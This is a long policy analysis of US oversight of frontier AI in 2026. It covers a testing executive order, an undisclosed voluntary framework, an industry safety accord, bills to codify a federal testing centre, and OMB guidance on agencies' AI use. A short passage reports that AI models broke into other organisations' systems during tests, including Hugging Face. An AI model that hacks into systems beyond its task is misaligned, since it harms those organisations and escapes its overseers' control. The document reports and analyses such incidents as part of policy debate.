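Trump nearly signed an order in late May. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had already invited leading AI executives when it abruptly postponed the signing. The draft gave the government 90 days with a model instead of 30, according to Your AI Reference (2026), a minor website that cites the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. The website also reports that the administration withdrew the draft because it feared weakening American companies against China.

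It is unclear whether the draft would have made the review mandatory. Lennett calls the draft "nearly identical" to the signed order, which suggests that the review was voluntary in both. Some accounts describe the draft's review as mandatory, perhaps because of the talk of pre-clearance in early May.

The length of the window matters because models improve quickly. The British institute found that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every five months. At that rate, it grows by about half in 90 days, but only by about 15% in 30. A company that waited 90 days could find its new model well behind a competitor's.

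### What the order of 2 June provides

The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) applies to "covered frontier models", which it defines by their ability to carry out cyber operations. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified set of tests and a threshold. The director of the NSA, the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, determines the threshold after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is not covered unless its cyber abilities cross the threshold.

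The same three bodies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a company can ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to the model, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" that will get early access. The order directs officials to consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but does not name its testing centre.

The order's 30-day window ends at the planned release to trusted partners, not at the later public release that news reports often cite. Suppose a company plans to give a model to selected banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. The government's window would open on 1 September at the earliest and close when the banks receive the model. Thirty days is a maximum, so under the order's wording the company could give officials the model on 28 September, three days before the banks receive it.

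One clause states that nothing in this part of the order authorizes a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. The clause does not remove powers that officials hold under other laws.

They used one of those powers within weeks. In mid-June BIS sent Anthropic an export control directive that forced it to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The government then worked with the company to strengthen the models' security before they returned to the market (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, some of whom officials approved individually.

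Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University quoted by 高, calls the result a "soft compliance" system, in which companies have no real room to refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security. The June episode supports her view, because a company deciding whether to share its next model voluntarily knows that BIS has already taken a competitor's model off the market.

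### A framework that only companies have seen

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework had been ready by the 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. According to Fortune (2026), officials reviewed the framework on 4 August with more than a dozen companies, which agreed to it. The framework does not cover open-weight models.

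The administration declined to publish the framework, although the order classifies only the tests and the threshold. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Five Democratic senators asked the White House what standards it applied and why it had restricted Anthropic's models.

In September, 28 organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress, also asked Trump to release the White House AI framework. In their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accept that some parts may have to stay secret, but argue that sharing the rules only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according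 to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### The accord of 29 September

Over the summer several companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic reported four cases of its own. Trump responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

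Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists those who signed the accord with Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. The White House now lists Musk's company as SpaceX. Microsoft attended the August meeting but did not sign.

Under the accord, each company runs controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent models from hacking into systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them separately. An independent committee of the company's board receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

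On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that director of national intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would lead it. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that it adopted a charter in mid-October. This made responsibility for the work clearer than in August, when the national cyber director and two cabinet secretaries shared it and no one was in overall charge.

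The accord had no deadlines until the task force met the six companies on 3 December. Each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. It must have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The last commitment is looser, since each company only "will aim to" have its board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

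The administration has announced no penalty for breaking the accord. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". A company whose model causes harm can still face a lawsuit, as OpenAI already does over the Hugging Face incident. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might also pursue one that falsely claimed to have had an audit. But a company that openly missed a deadline would probably face only bad publicity and the president's anger.

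### Compared with the duties of 2023

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 | Accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Computing power used in training, or size of a cluster | Cyber abilities above a classified threshold | Training and deploying frontier models |
| What companies provide | Training plans, security measures and test results | Access to the model | Internal controls and outside audits |
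| Who receives it | Commerce Department | Government agencies, including the NSA | The company's own board committee |
| When | Continuing, including before training | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | First steps by 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| Compulsory? | Yes | No | No |

Trump's order goes further than Biden's in that officials can test models themselves. Under Biden's order, officials were to receive the results of tests that companies had run on their own models. Government testers might find a weakness that a company cannot report because it overlooked it or tested for it badly.

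Biden's 2023 order covered planned training runs, so officials could have known about a model before it existed. Under the 2026 order, they may first see a model a few weeks before the company's partners do, and a company that decides not to release a model outside its own offices may never have to consider sharing it. The 2026 order is also narrower, because its threshold depends only on cyber abilities, while the reports required under Biden's order had to include tests for biological weapons and self-replication.

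The accord covers more of these risks, but its reports stay inside the company. A worsening trend in test results would have reached Commerce officials under the 2023 duty, but under the accord it reaches directors, who may act on it but also have a duty to shareholders. The published commitments do not require them to report it to the task force.

### Flexibility and enforcement

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all described the June order as an important step, Fortune (2026) reports. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, supported the accord, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that it leaves other questions open.

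Voluntary arrangements can also start quickly. Officials finished the framework in 60 days, while BIS never completed its reporting rule. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference in speed, because BIS sent out its mandatory survey within 88 days of Biden's order. Flexibility is a better argument for voluntary arrangements, because the NSA can revise its tests whenever models change, whereas a fixed computing threshold goes out of date.

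Cooperation is harder to assess. Some of the companies that have handed over models did so after seeing what happened to Anthropic in June, so they may have acted out of caution rather than goodwill.

Critics of the accord focus on enforcement. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks. Even two of the signatories, Amodei and Zuckerberg, described the accord as only "a start". Amodei has called for slower development, but Zuckerberg is not known for that view. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that the accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations".

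The critics are right about the accord. Listed companies choose and pay their own auditors, as AI companies do under the accord, but US law requires audits of listed companies' accounts and sets standards for them. An AI company can choose an undemanding auditor, give it a narrow task and still meet the December deadline. Reputable auditors and public reports would reduce this problem, but the published commitments require neither.

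The June order has a different weakness. The government can put real pressure on companies, but no public rule sets out when it will do so or lets outsiders check whether it treats competitors alike. The senators' questions about Anthropic illustrate the problem. Without a published standard, nobody outside the administration can judge whether the restrictions were a sensible precaution or arbitrary.

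### What a new president could do in January 2029

Suppose a president who opposes all these arrangements takes office on 20 January 2029.

| Element | How to end it | What might remain |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Sign a new executive order | Test results at the NSA; powers under other laws |
| Early-access framework | Tell officials to stop accepting models | Offers of access that companies choose to make |
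| Accord | Disown it, or ignore it | Teams and auditors that companies choose to keep |
| Super Intelligence Force | Dissolve it or stop calling meetings | The members' own agencies and their powers |
| Deadlines of December and January | Nothing, because they will have passed | Standards that companies have adopted |

The president could do all of this on the first day, without a vote in Congress. Because the framework is not a regulation, officials could drop it without taking public comments. A company would have little basis to sue to keep the June order in force because, by its own terms, the order creates no enforceable rights.

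The president might find it even easier to stop new tests while leaving the order in place, by appointing an NSA director who sets the threshold so high that no model crosses it. The wording of the mandate would not change, and because the threshold is classified, the public might not find out for years.

The June order provides no new funds and depends on money Congress has already appropriated, so a new administration could also move the testers to other work. The results they had collected would be more durable if they were stored at the NSA rather than in White House files, which normally go to the National Archives when a president leaves.

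The accord differs from the other elements because private companies carry out much of what it calls for. A new president could stop asking about the audits but could not easily forbid them, and a company might continue them if it found them useful or if its investors and insurers wanted them. The companies can also abandon the accord before 2029, while the president who signed it is still in office.

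## Attempts in Congress to put the US centre into law

A president acting alone can end the voluntary arrangements of 2026, but could not abolish a testing centre that Congress had established by statute. Members of both parties have tried to pass such a statute since 2024, but none of their bills had become law by early December 2026. The most advanced bill would protect the centre's existence and legal name, but a later administration could still do almost everything that the current one did to the centre in 2026.

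### The bills of 2024

The Senate Commerce Committee approved a version of the Future of AI Innovation Act by voice vote in 2024, according to MeriTalk. That September, the House Science Committee approved a separate bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, who co-led the House's AI task force. Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee* reports that the bill aimed to establish a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability" to research the robustness, resilience and safety of AI systems.

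Lack of time was probably one reason both bills stalled. MacKenzie, in *In Pre-Election Push, Congress Sends AI Bills Through Committee*, noted that Congress was about to adjourn until after the election. That left a short session in which the two chambers would also have had to agree on a single text. Both bills expired when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, 17 days before Trump revoked Biden's order.

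The institute survived even though Congress passed neither bill. If either had passed, Lutnick could not have rewritten the centre's task so freely by press release in June 2025, because he would have had to work within duties set by law.

### The House bill of June 2026

Obernolte tried again with the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, which he introduced on 18 June 2026. He had argued that it was unhealthy for each administration to start a new agency, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed, MeriTalk reports. The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to none on 25 June, according to its record of the session, *Full Committee Markup*.

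The committee worked from a revised text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). It would give the commerce secretary 60 days to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST. Its initials would again be CAISI, although the administration has since renamed the existing centre CAISSI.

The director would have to evaluate AI systems from the United States and adversary countries, and offer developers voluntary agreements for testing cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Other duties include helping NIST's laboratories with voluntary standards and comparing American progress in AI with that of adversaries. The centre would have no power to regulate. It already performs most of these duties, but the bill leaves out one task Lutnick gave it in 2025, opposing foreign regulation of American technology.

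Members adopted three amendments by voice vote, on standards for AI agents, on research into explaining how models work, and on AI systems that do AI research autonomously. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, withdrew a fourth, the *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would have added "model misalignment" and "model sabotage" to the threats the centre must address, along with risks to children. Without it, the bill's list of threats consists mainly of things outsiders do to a model, such as stealing it or tricking it into ignoring its safeguards, and does not mention a model that works against its own developer.

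The bill authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice the maximum that Congress appropriated for 2026. Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If each technical employee costs $250,000 a year, $20 million would pay for 80 people and $100 million for 400, with nothing left for computing. Either sum would only be an authorization, so Congress could still appropriate $10 million or nothing at all.

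Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap of 15 "critical technical experts", whom the secretary could hire outside the normal civil service rules and pay up to the vice president's salary. The committee treated the cap as a limit on experts only. But it applies to appointments "under this subsection", which also covers the centre's ordinary staff, so a secretary who wanted a small centre could read it strictly, as a limit of 15 on everyone the secretary appoints.

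### What a later administration could still do

If H.R. 9363 became law, a secretary could not lawfully close the centre, move it out of NIST or change its legal name. An administration could still use another name in public, as Trump did in 2025 when he authorized "Department of War" as a secondary title for the Department of Defense, whose legal name only Congress can change. The bill also requires the secretary to establish "a center" without mentioning the existing one. Officials would presumably convert CAISSI into the new centre, but no clause requires them to keep CAISSI's agreements with companies or continue its series of tests.

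The secretary would have to appoint a qualified director within three months of the bill becoming law, but the bill does not specify the qualifications. It also sets no term of office, no grounds for dismissal and no deadline for filling a later vacancy. A secretary could therefore dismiss the director a week after appointing them and leave an acting head in charge indefinitely.

The bill would require testing, since the director "shall" conduct evaluations, but it does not specify how many, how often or of which models. The director would have 180 days to work with White House, intelligence and cybersecurity officials to define which systems are covered, and could revise the definition later. A director who wanted to do little could define covered systems narrowly and test one American and one Chinese model a year.

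The bill's only recurring deadline is for an annual report to two congressional committees, due within 90 days of the president's budget request. If the president submits the next request on the legal deadline, 1 February 2027, and the bill is law by then, the report would be due by 2 May. It would have to cover the centre's budget, goals and staffing gaps, new AI capabilities that affect national security, and how American systems compare with those of adversaries.

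This clause comes closest to an anti-drift provision because it specifies what the report must cover, who receives it and how often. Its weaknesses are that the secretary would write the report rather than the director, that a late budget would delay it, and that it could describe trends in general terms without giving any test results.

The director "may" publish an evaluation but would not have to. The 16 June text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), required the centre to publish its standards and guidelines, but the committee's version dropped that duty. It also added a requirement that publications go through NIST's internal review, which might discourage political editing, but this requirement applies only as far as the director considers it "practicable and appropriate".

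The centre also could not publish information from a developer without its consent, and no government could use that information to regulate the developer's related activities. These limits make companies more willing to cooperate, but they might also stop officials from acting on what they learn. For example, if a developer told the centre about a dangerous flaw, BIS might be unable to use that disclosure to restrict the model in the way it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026.

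The bill does not restrict staff transfers or set a minimum number of staff. It entitles the director to take part in any White House process on AI policy and to send assessments directly to the National Security Council, but neither right would prevent White House officials from taking over the centre's management.

Of everything that happened to the centre in 2026, H.R. 9363 would have made only the new name unlawful.

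### The Senate bill and the Obernolte-Trahan draft

In February 2026 two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a new version of their 2024 bill. Its section on the centre has no expiry date, but it specifies no amount of funding and leaves NIST's director in charge instead of creating a director for the centre. It lists 17 functions, including helping with red-team tests and listing occupations that need AI training.

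One clause in the Senate bill would let only the centre and the company itself access a company's confidential material. This might keep the material from White House officials, unless they counted as part of the centre. The clause would not cover results that the centre's own testers produced.

On 4 June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much broader draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would put the centre into law and require reports from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The draft counts later fine-tuning towards that total, a question BIS left open in its 2024 proposed rule.

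| | House bill, H.R. 9363 | Senate bill, S. 3952 | Obernolte-Trahan draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline to establish the centre | 60 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Director of the centre | Within three months | No such post | Within three months of the centre's creation |
| Publishing results | Optional | Optional, in combined and anonymous form | Summaries of outside audits required, but with no date |
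| Yearly report to Congress | On budget, goals and AI capabilities | On the work of an advisory consortium | On budget, goals and AI capabilities |
| Authorized funding | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | No sum for the centre | $100 million a year, 2027–2029, plus fees |
| Expiry of the centre's legal basis | Five years after enactment | None | Three years after enactment |

The draft would do the most to protect the centre's staffing and funding. It has no cap on technical experts, and it would let the director charge fees to large developers and the outside auditors the centre licenses. The centre could spend this money without waiting for an appropriation. The director would have to set the fees through notice and comment, so a later director could not cancel them immediately. However, the draft does not require the director to charge any fees.

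It would also require developers to release a report on each new frontier model no later than the model itself, so this information would not depend on the centre's willingness to publish. The report would have to include the results of their catastrophic risk assessments. Developers would have 15 days to report a serious safety incident to the centre. Each violation could cost up to $1 million, and every day of a continuing violation would count separately.

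State attorneys general could choose to receive the incident reports and could themselves sue developers. If a new administration told federal officials not to enforce the law, which is how the AI Diffusion Rule ended, a state could still take a developer to court. This is the best protection against non-enforcement in any of these texts. But states would join under regulations written by the commerce secretary, who could delay the arrangement by not writing them.

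The draft's expiry date weakens it. If the draft became law in January 2027, the centre's statutory basis would end in January 2030, a year after the next president takes office. On the same assumption, the House bill would last until January 2032. A new president who disliked the centre could wait for either law to expire instead of asking Congress to repeal it.

### Objections and the sponsors' answers

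The broader draft would also preempt, or override, some state AI laws for three years. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called this a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft for addressing catastrophic risk, but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

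Trahan's office answered that transparency, audits and whistleblower protections belong at the federal level, and that state attorneys general would still enforce them. Both sponsors said they had published a draft to invite changes. Companies objected instead to the audits and the duty to share data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

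Congress could codify the centre without this trade. H.R. 9363 would do so with no general preemption of state AI laws, and it would require far less of developers than the package would. The bill's unanimous approval in committee suggests that codification alone is much less controversial than the package's other provisions.

The other complaint is that the centre would get too little money, and the sponsors largely agree. Obernolte said it would have too many responsibilities for $20 million. Babin, in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, said the right figure was perhaps higher than those in the proposed amendments, but did not want the sum to endanger the bill. Both promised to return to the funding before a vote in the full House. That is a reasonable tactic, but a low figure in the law could become the amount appropriators treat as normal. Even the full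 $20 million would be about a quarter of the British institute's budget.

There is also a case against writing the mandate of such a young body into law at all. The centre's priorities have moved within three years from authenticating content to Chinese models and cyberattacks, and Congress cannot amend a statute at that pace. H.R. 9363 therefore lets the director define the systems to be covered and take any other action needed for the centre's work, but a director can use the same freedom to shrink the mandate.

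Requiring the centre to publish a summary of every evaluation within a fixed number of days would avoid most of this problem, because the requirement would cover whatever the centre chose to test. The Obernolte-Trahan draft already has suitable wording in its rule on audit summaries, which allows redactions to protect trade secrets, national security and public safety. None of the three texts applies such a requirement to the centre's own tests.

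### Where the bills stand in December 2026

AIP's bill tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists the June committee vote as the last action on H.R. 9363, and the full House does not appear to have voted on it since. The Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee in February and does not seem to have moved since. On 27 April, Lieu introduced another bill with a section on the centre, and BillTrack50's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) lists it as still in committee.

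The sponsors of the Obernolte-Trahan draft released it without giving a date for introducing it, FedScoop reported. Part of it reached the House on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill on audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). In October Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and a sponsor of the Senate bill, presented her own framework for "catastrophic" AI risks. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the framework as comprehensive, but it is unclear whether it would put the centre into law.

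These proposals compete with many others for Congress's time. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). In November, a bipartisan group proposed another body, a board to review cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

The annual defence policy bill may offer the best chance of passing a measure on the centre this year, because Congress almost always passes the bill and members attach unrelated measures to it. The 2020 law on AI research that H.R. 9363 would amend was part of a defence act. Industry groups want Congress to use the defence bill to renew a law on sharing information about cyber threats, which the Obernolte-Trahan draft would also renew (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law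 through defense authorization*). It is unclear whether this year's bill will include anything on the centre.

The midterm elections of 3 November have not yet changed the status of these bills, because the new members do not take their seats until 3 January 2027. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, argue that Congress, not the states, must now act decisively. But any bill not enacted by 3 January will expire, as the bills of 2024 did. The sponsors of H.R. 9363 would then have to reintroduce it and could not rely on the committee's 29 votes.

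## Federal guidance on government use of AI: a duty set by statute

Congress has not put the testing centre into law, but it passed two laws on the government's own use of AI before 2023. They require the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees the management of federal agencies, to issue guidance and to make agencies list their AI uses, whoever is president. When Trump returned to office, OMB replaced Biden's guidance with a looser version, and agencies kept publishing their lists.

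### What the two laws require

The *AI in Government Act of 2020* (U.S. Congress, 2020), which became law that December, gave OMB 270 days to send every agency a memo on buying and using AI. The memo must cover officials' responsibilities, ways to remove barriers to AI while protecting civil liberties and security, and best practices for finding and reducing discrimination. Each agency then has 180 days to publish a plan for following the memo, or a statement that it does not use AI and does not expect to. OMB must update the memo within two years, then every two years for the next ten years.

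The Advancing American AI Act of December 2022 directs OMB to require each agency to keep an inventory of its current and planned AI uses, share it with other agencies and make it public as far as law and policy allow. The Act appears as a note in the U.S. Code's *Responsibility of Director*. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. Congress took the idea from Executive Order 13960, which Trump signed on 3 December 2020, near the end of his first term.

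Neither law sets a penalty for missing a deadline. The first memo was due by 23 September 2021, during the Biden administration. OMB issued it two and a half years late, on 28 March 2024, after Biden's Executive Order 14110 had also required OMB to write guidance.

### The two memos compared

OMB replaced its 2024 memo, M-24-10 (*Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*), with M-25-21 (*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*) on 3 April 2025, ten days after Trump's deadline for revising the 2024 memo. M-24-10 stayed in force until its replacement was issued, so agencies were never without guidance.

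| | M-24-10, March 2024 | M-25-21, April 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officers | One in each agency within 60 days | The same, with a lower minimum grade at smaller agencies | Kept |
| Public inventories | Yearly, plus totals for uses left off the list | Yearly | Mostly kept |
| Risky uses | "Safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI | "High-impact" AI | Merged and narrowed |
| Minimum safeguards | Nine, plus six more for rights-impacting AI | Seven | Loosened |
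| Waivers | Chief AI officer decides in writing, tells OMB within 30 days and the agency publishes a summary | The same | Kept |
| Pilot projects | No general exemption | Exempt if limited in scale and duration and certified by the chief AI officer | Loosened |
| Deadline for safeguards | 1 December 2024, with extensions of up to a year | 3 April 2026 | Postponed |
| Agency AI strategies | Within 365 days | Within 180 days | Brought forward |

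The safeguards changed less than the drop in their number suggests, because OMB combined some of them. Agencies must still test a high-impact system before using it, assess its likely effects, have someone outside the development team review that assessment, monitor the system, train its operators, offer appeals, and make sure humans can intervene. They must stop using any system that does not comply.

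OMB dropped several of agencies' duties to people affected by their AI systems. Suppose an agency stops a woman's benefit payments because an AI system flagged her claim as fraudulent. Under M-24-10, the agency normally had to tell her that it had used AI in the decision and how to contact the agency. Under M-25-21, she should still have access to human review where appropriate, but the agency need not tell her that AI was involved, so she may not know there is anything to challenge. OMB also removed the right to choose a human alternative in some other decisions and the duty to test whether a system works less well for some demographic groups.

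M-25-21 narrowed the categories of AI that M-24-10 treated as risky. Both memos define risky AI mainly as AI whose output is a "principal basis" for an important decision, and both list uses that officials must presume to be risky. The presumption in M-24-10 applied if AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome, but in M-25-21 it applies only if the AI is a principal basis for the decision. A tool that ranks job applicants for a human recruiter clearly influences who gets hired, but an agency can argue that the recruiter's judgment is the principal basis. OMB also dropped some uses from the list, including election infrastructure, detecting emotions and monitoring students.

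Under M-24-10, only a chief AI officer could decide that a listed use was not risky after all, and only after a documented risk assessment. Under M-25-21, another suitable official can decide this and notify the chief AI officer in writing.

M-24-10 already required agencies to disclose waivers publicly, though Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) credits the new memo with adding that duty. Under both memos, the official who grants waivers is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency, which gives that official a reason to grant them readily.

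OMB replaced Biden's safeguards only four months after they took effect and gave agencies another year to comply. The later deadline may have mattered more than any change in wording.

### What agencies had done by 2026

Agencies largely complied with the duty to publish inventories. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, 105% more than the year before. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives a smaller increase, probably because it compares 2025 with a later version of the 2024 total. OMB had moved the publication deadline from 2 December 2025 to 28 January 2026 because of a 43-day government shutdown. Some agencies missed the later date too. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, first released its list on 10 February, according to EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory*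 (2026).

Part of the growth reflects better reporting. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects it had left out.

High-impact uses made up 12% of the 2025 inventory, compared with roughly 16% for the two older categories in 2024. Their number still rose, from around 300 to about 430, because the inventory grew. NASA reported hundreds of uses and classed only one as high-impact. Excluding NASA raises the 2025 share to about 13.5%, so it explains less than half of the fall. The rest of the fall could be because agencies' newer uses were less risky or because officials applied the label less often, and the change of definition makes it hard to tell which. Officials also put 110 uses in a new group for those presumed to be high-impact but found not to be.

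Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that many agencies justified this by saying the AI was not the principal basis for a decision, a test she called "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden policies, would instead ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process. Her test would be easier to apply but would also cover many minor uses. It would have improved the Biden memo too, since that memo's definitions also used the phrase "principal basis".

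Compliance with the safeguards is less certain. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications in 2025* reports that the FBI had nine high-impact uses, including facial recognition, and had not completed the required impact assessments ahead of the April 2026 deadline. Other parts of the Justice Department were also behind. Around the deadline, several agencies added detail to their inventories, and some removed the high-impact label from certain uses. An agency can remove the label because the use never met the definition or because removing it is easier than doing the assessment.

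The lists have also become less informative in places. Friedler noted that the Department of Veterans Affairs had described its protections for veterans in more detail in 2024. Some agencies do not give every use the permanent identifier OMB requires, which makes systems hard to track from year to year.

### Why the guidance survived

OMB's own documents support the view that the statutes made a difference. A footnote in M-25-21 states that the AI in Government Act "required the issuance of this memorandum". OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) let agencies report 20 common types of use, such as transcribing meetings and drafting documents, on a single form, clearly to spare them the work of listing every use of ordinary office software. But OMB explained that agencies still had to report these uses "to fulfill statutory obligations".

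The inventories were probably easier to keep because they continued Trump's own policy, but this cannot account for all of them. M-25-21 repeatedly cites his 2020 order, and Brookings traces a consistent approach from that order through both later administrations. However, the order did not cover independent regulatory agencies, which both statutes include in their definition of "agency". The Federal Reserve, one of these agencies, published inventories for 2024 and 2025. Its web page, *AI Use Case Inventory*, cites the AI in Government Act and M-25-21 as the reason and does not mention Trump's order.

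Neither the statutes nor the 2020 order explains why OMB kept chief AI officers in their present form. Biden's order created the role, while Congress had only asked for guidance on the responsibilities of officials who manage AI. The minimum safeguards also go beyond the statutes, which do not require agencies to test AI systems before use or shut down noncompliant ones.

The best explanation for why these parts survived is that they were useful. The administration wanted agencies to adopt AI faster, and an agency needs someone to choose systems, find money for them and deal with problems. At least 57 agencies had appointed chief AI officers by July 2024, so abolishing the role would have wasted work already done. When the White House (2025) announced the new memos, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" for slow adoption but also said the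 policies would increase public trust. Officials who want people to accept AI in public services have a reason to keep some safeguards. It probably also helped that the rules bind agencies directly and developers only through contracts, which gave companies less reason to lobby against them.

The requirements OMB dropped fit this account. The statutes did not require notices to individuals, human alternatives or published totals for military uses, and these measures helped outsiders more than the agencies using AI. The statutes seem to have set a minimum, and the administration kept whatever else it found useful.

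In *The White House Sets Forth Vision For AI Procurement And Deployment*, Covington & Burling lawyers Lee, Huffman and colleagues (2025) describe a "significant and rapid shift" in federal AI policy under Trump. They are looking at policy as a whole, including exports, data centres and the rules for industry, where far more changed than in the guidance on government use of AI. Their account is compatible with continuity in that guidance, and makes that continuity more striking.

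We still cannot fully separate the three explanations using this case, because each was a reason to keep the guidance in 2025. A better test would come under a president who disliked the inventories and had not helped start them.

### How little the statutes fix

The AI in Government Act requires OMB to issue a memo but leaves its strictness almost entirely to OMB. A future director could replace M-25-21 with a few pages of recommendations and no binding safeguards, and still comply if the text covered the subjects Congress listed. Even on the listed subjects, OMB can do little. Congress asked for best practices on discrimination, and M-25-21 does little more than have agencies describe any data on protected groups and any plans to prevent unlawful discrimination.

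A president can also use the same guidance for new purposes. In July 2025 Trump ordered OMB to tell agencies to buy only language models that meet his standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality".

Officials can loosen the rules without amending the memo. M-25-21 lists pre-employment screening among the uses presumed to be high-impact. According to *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026), the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, advised in August 2026 that AI used to help evaluate applicants probably falls outside that category.

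In the 2022 Act, Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to issue policies on AI that give "full consideration" to privacy and civil rights. The department's revised directive took effect in September 2026. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reports that the directive keeps a ban on improper large-scale surveillance but lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the ban.

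The department has the policy Congress asked for, but one official can suspend its most important limit. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that such a waiver needs no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no end date. A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, which provides some protection. But M-25-21 contains no such ban, so its rules on reporting waivers would presumably not apply.

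The inventory duty is also temporary. It runs for five years from early 2023, so it will end in about February 2028 unless Congress extends it. When the next president takes office in January 2029, the inventories may be required only by Trump's 2020 order and OMB's memo. The duty to keep updating the memo lasts until 2036.

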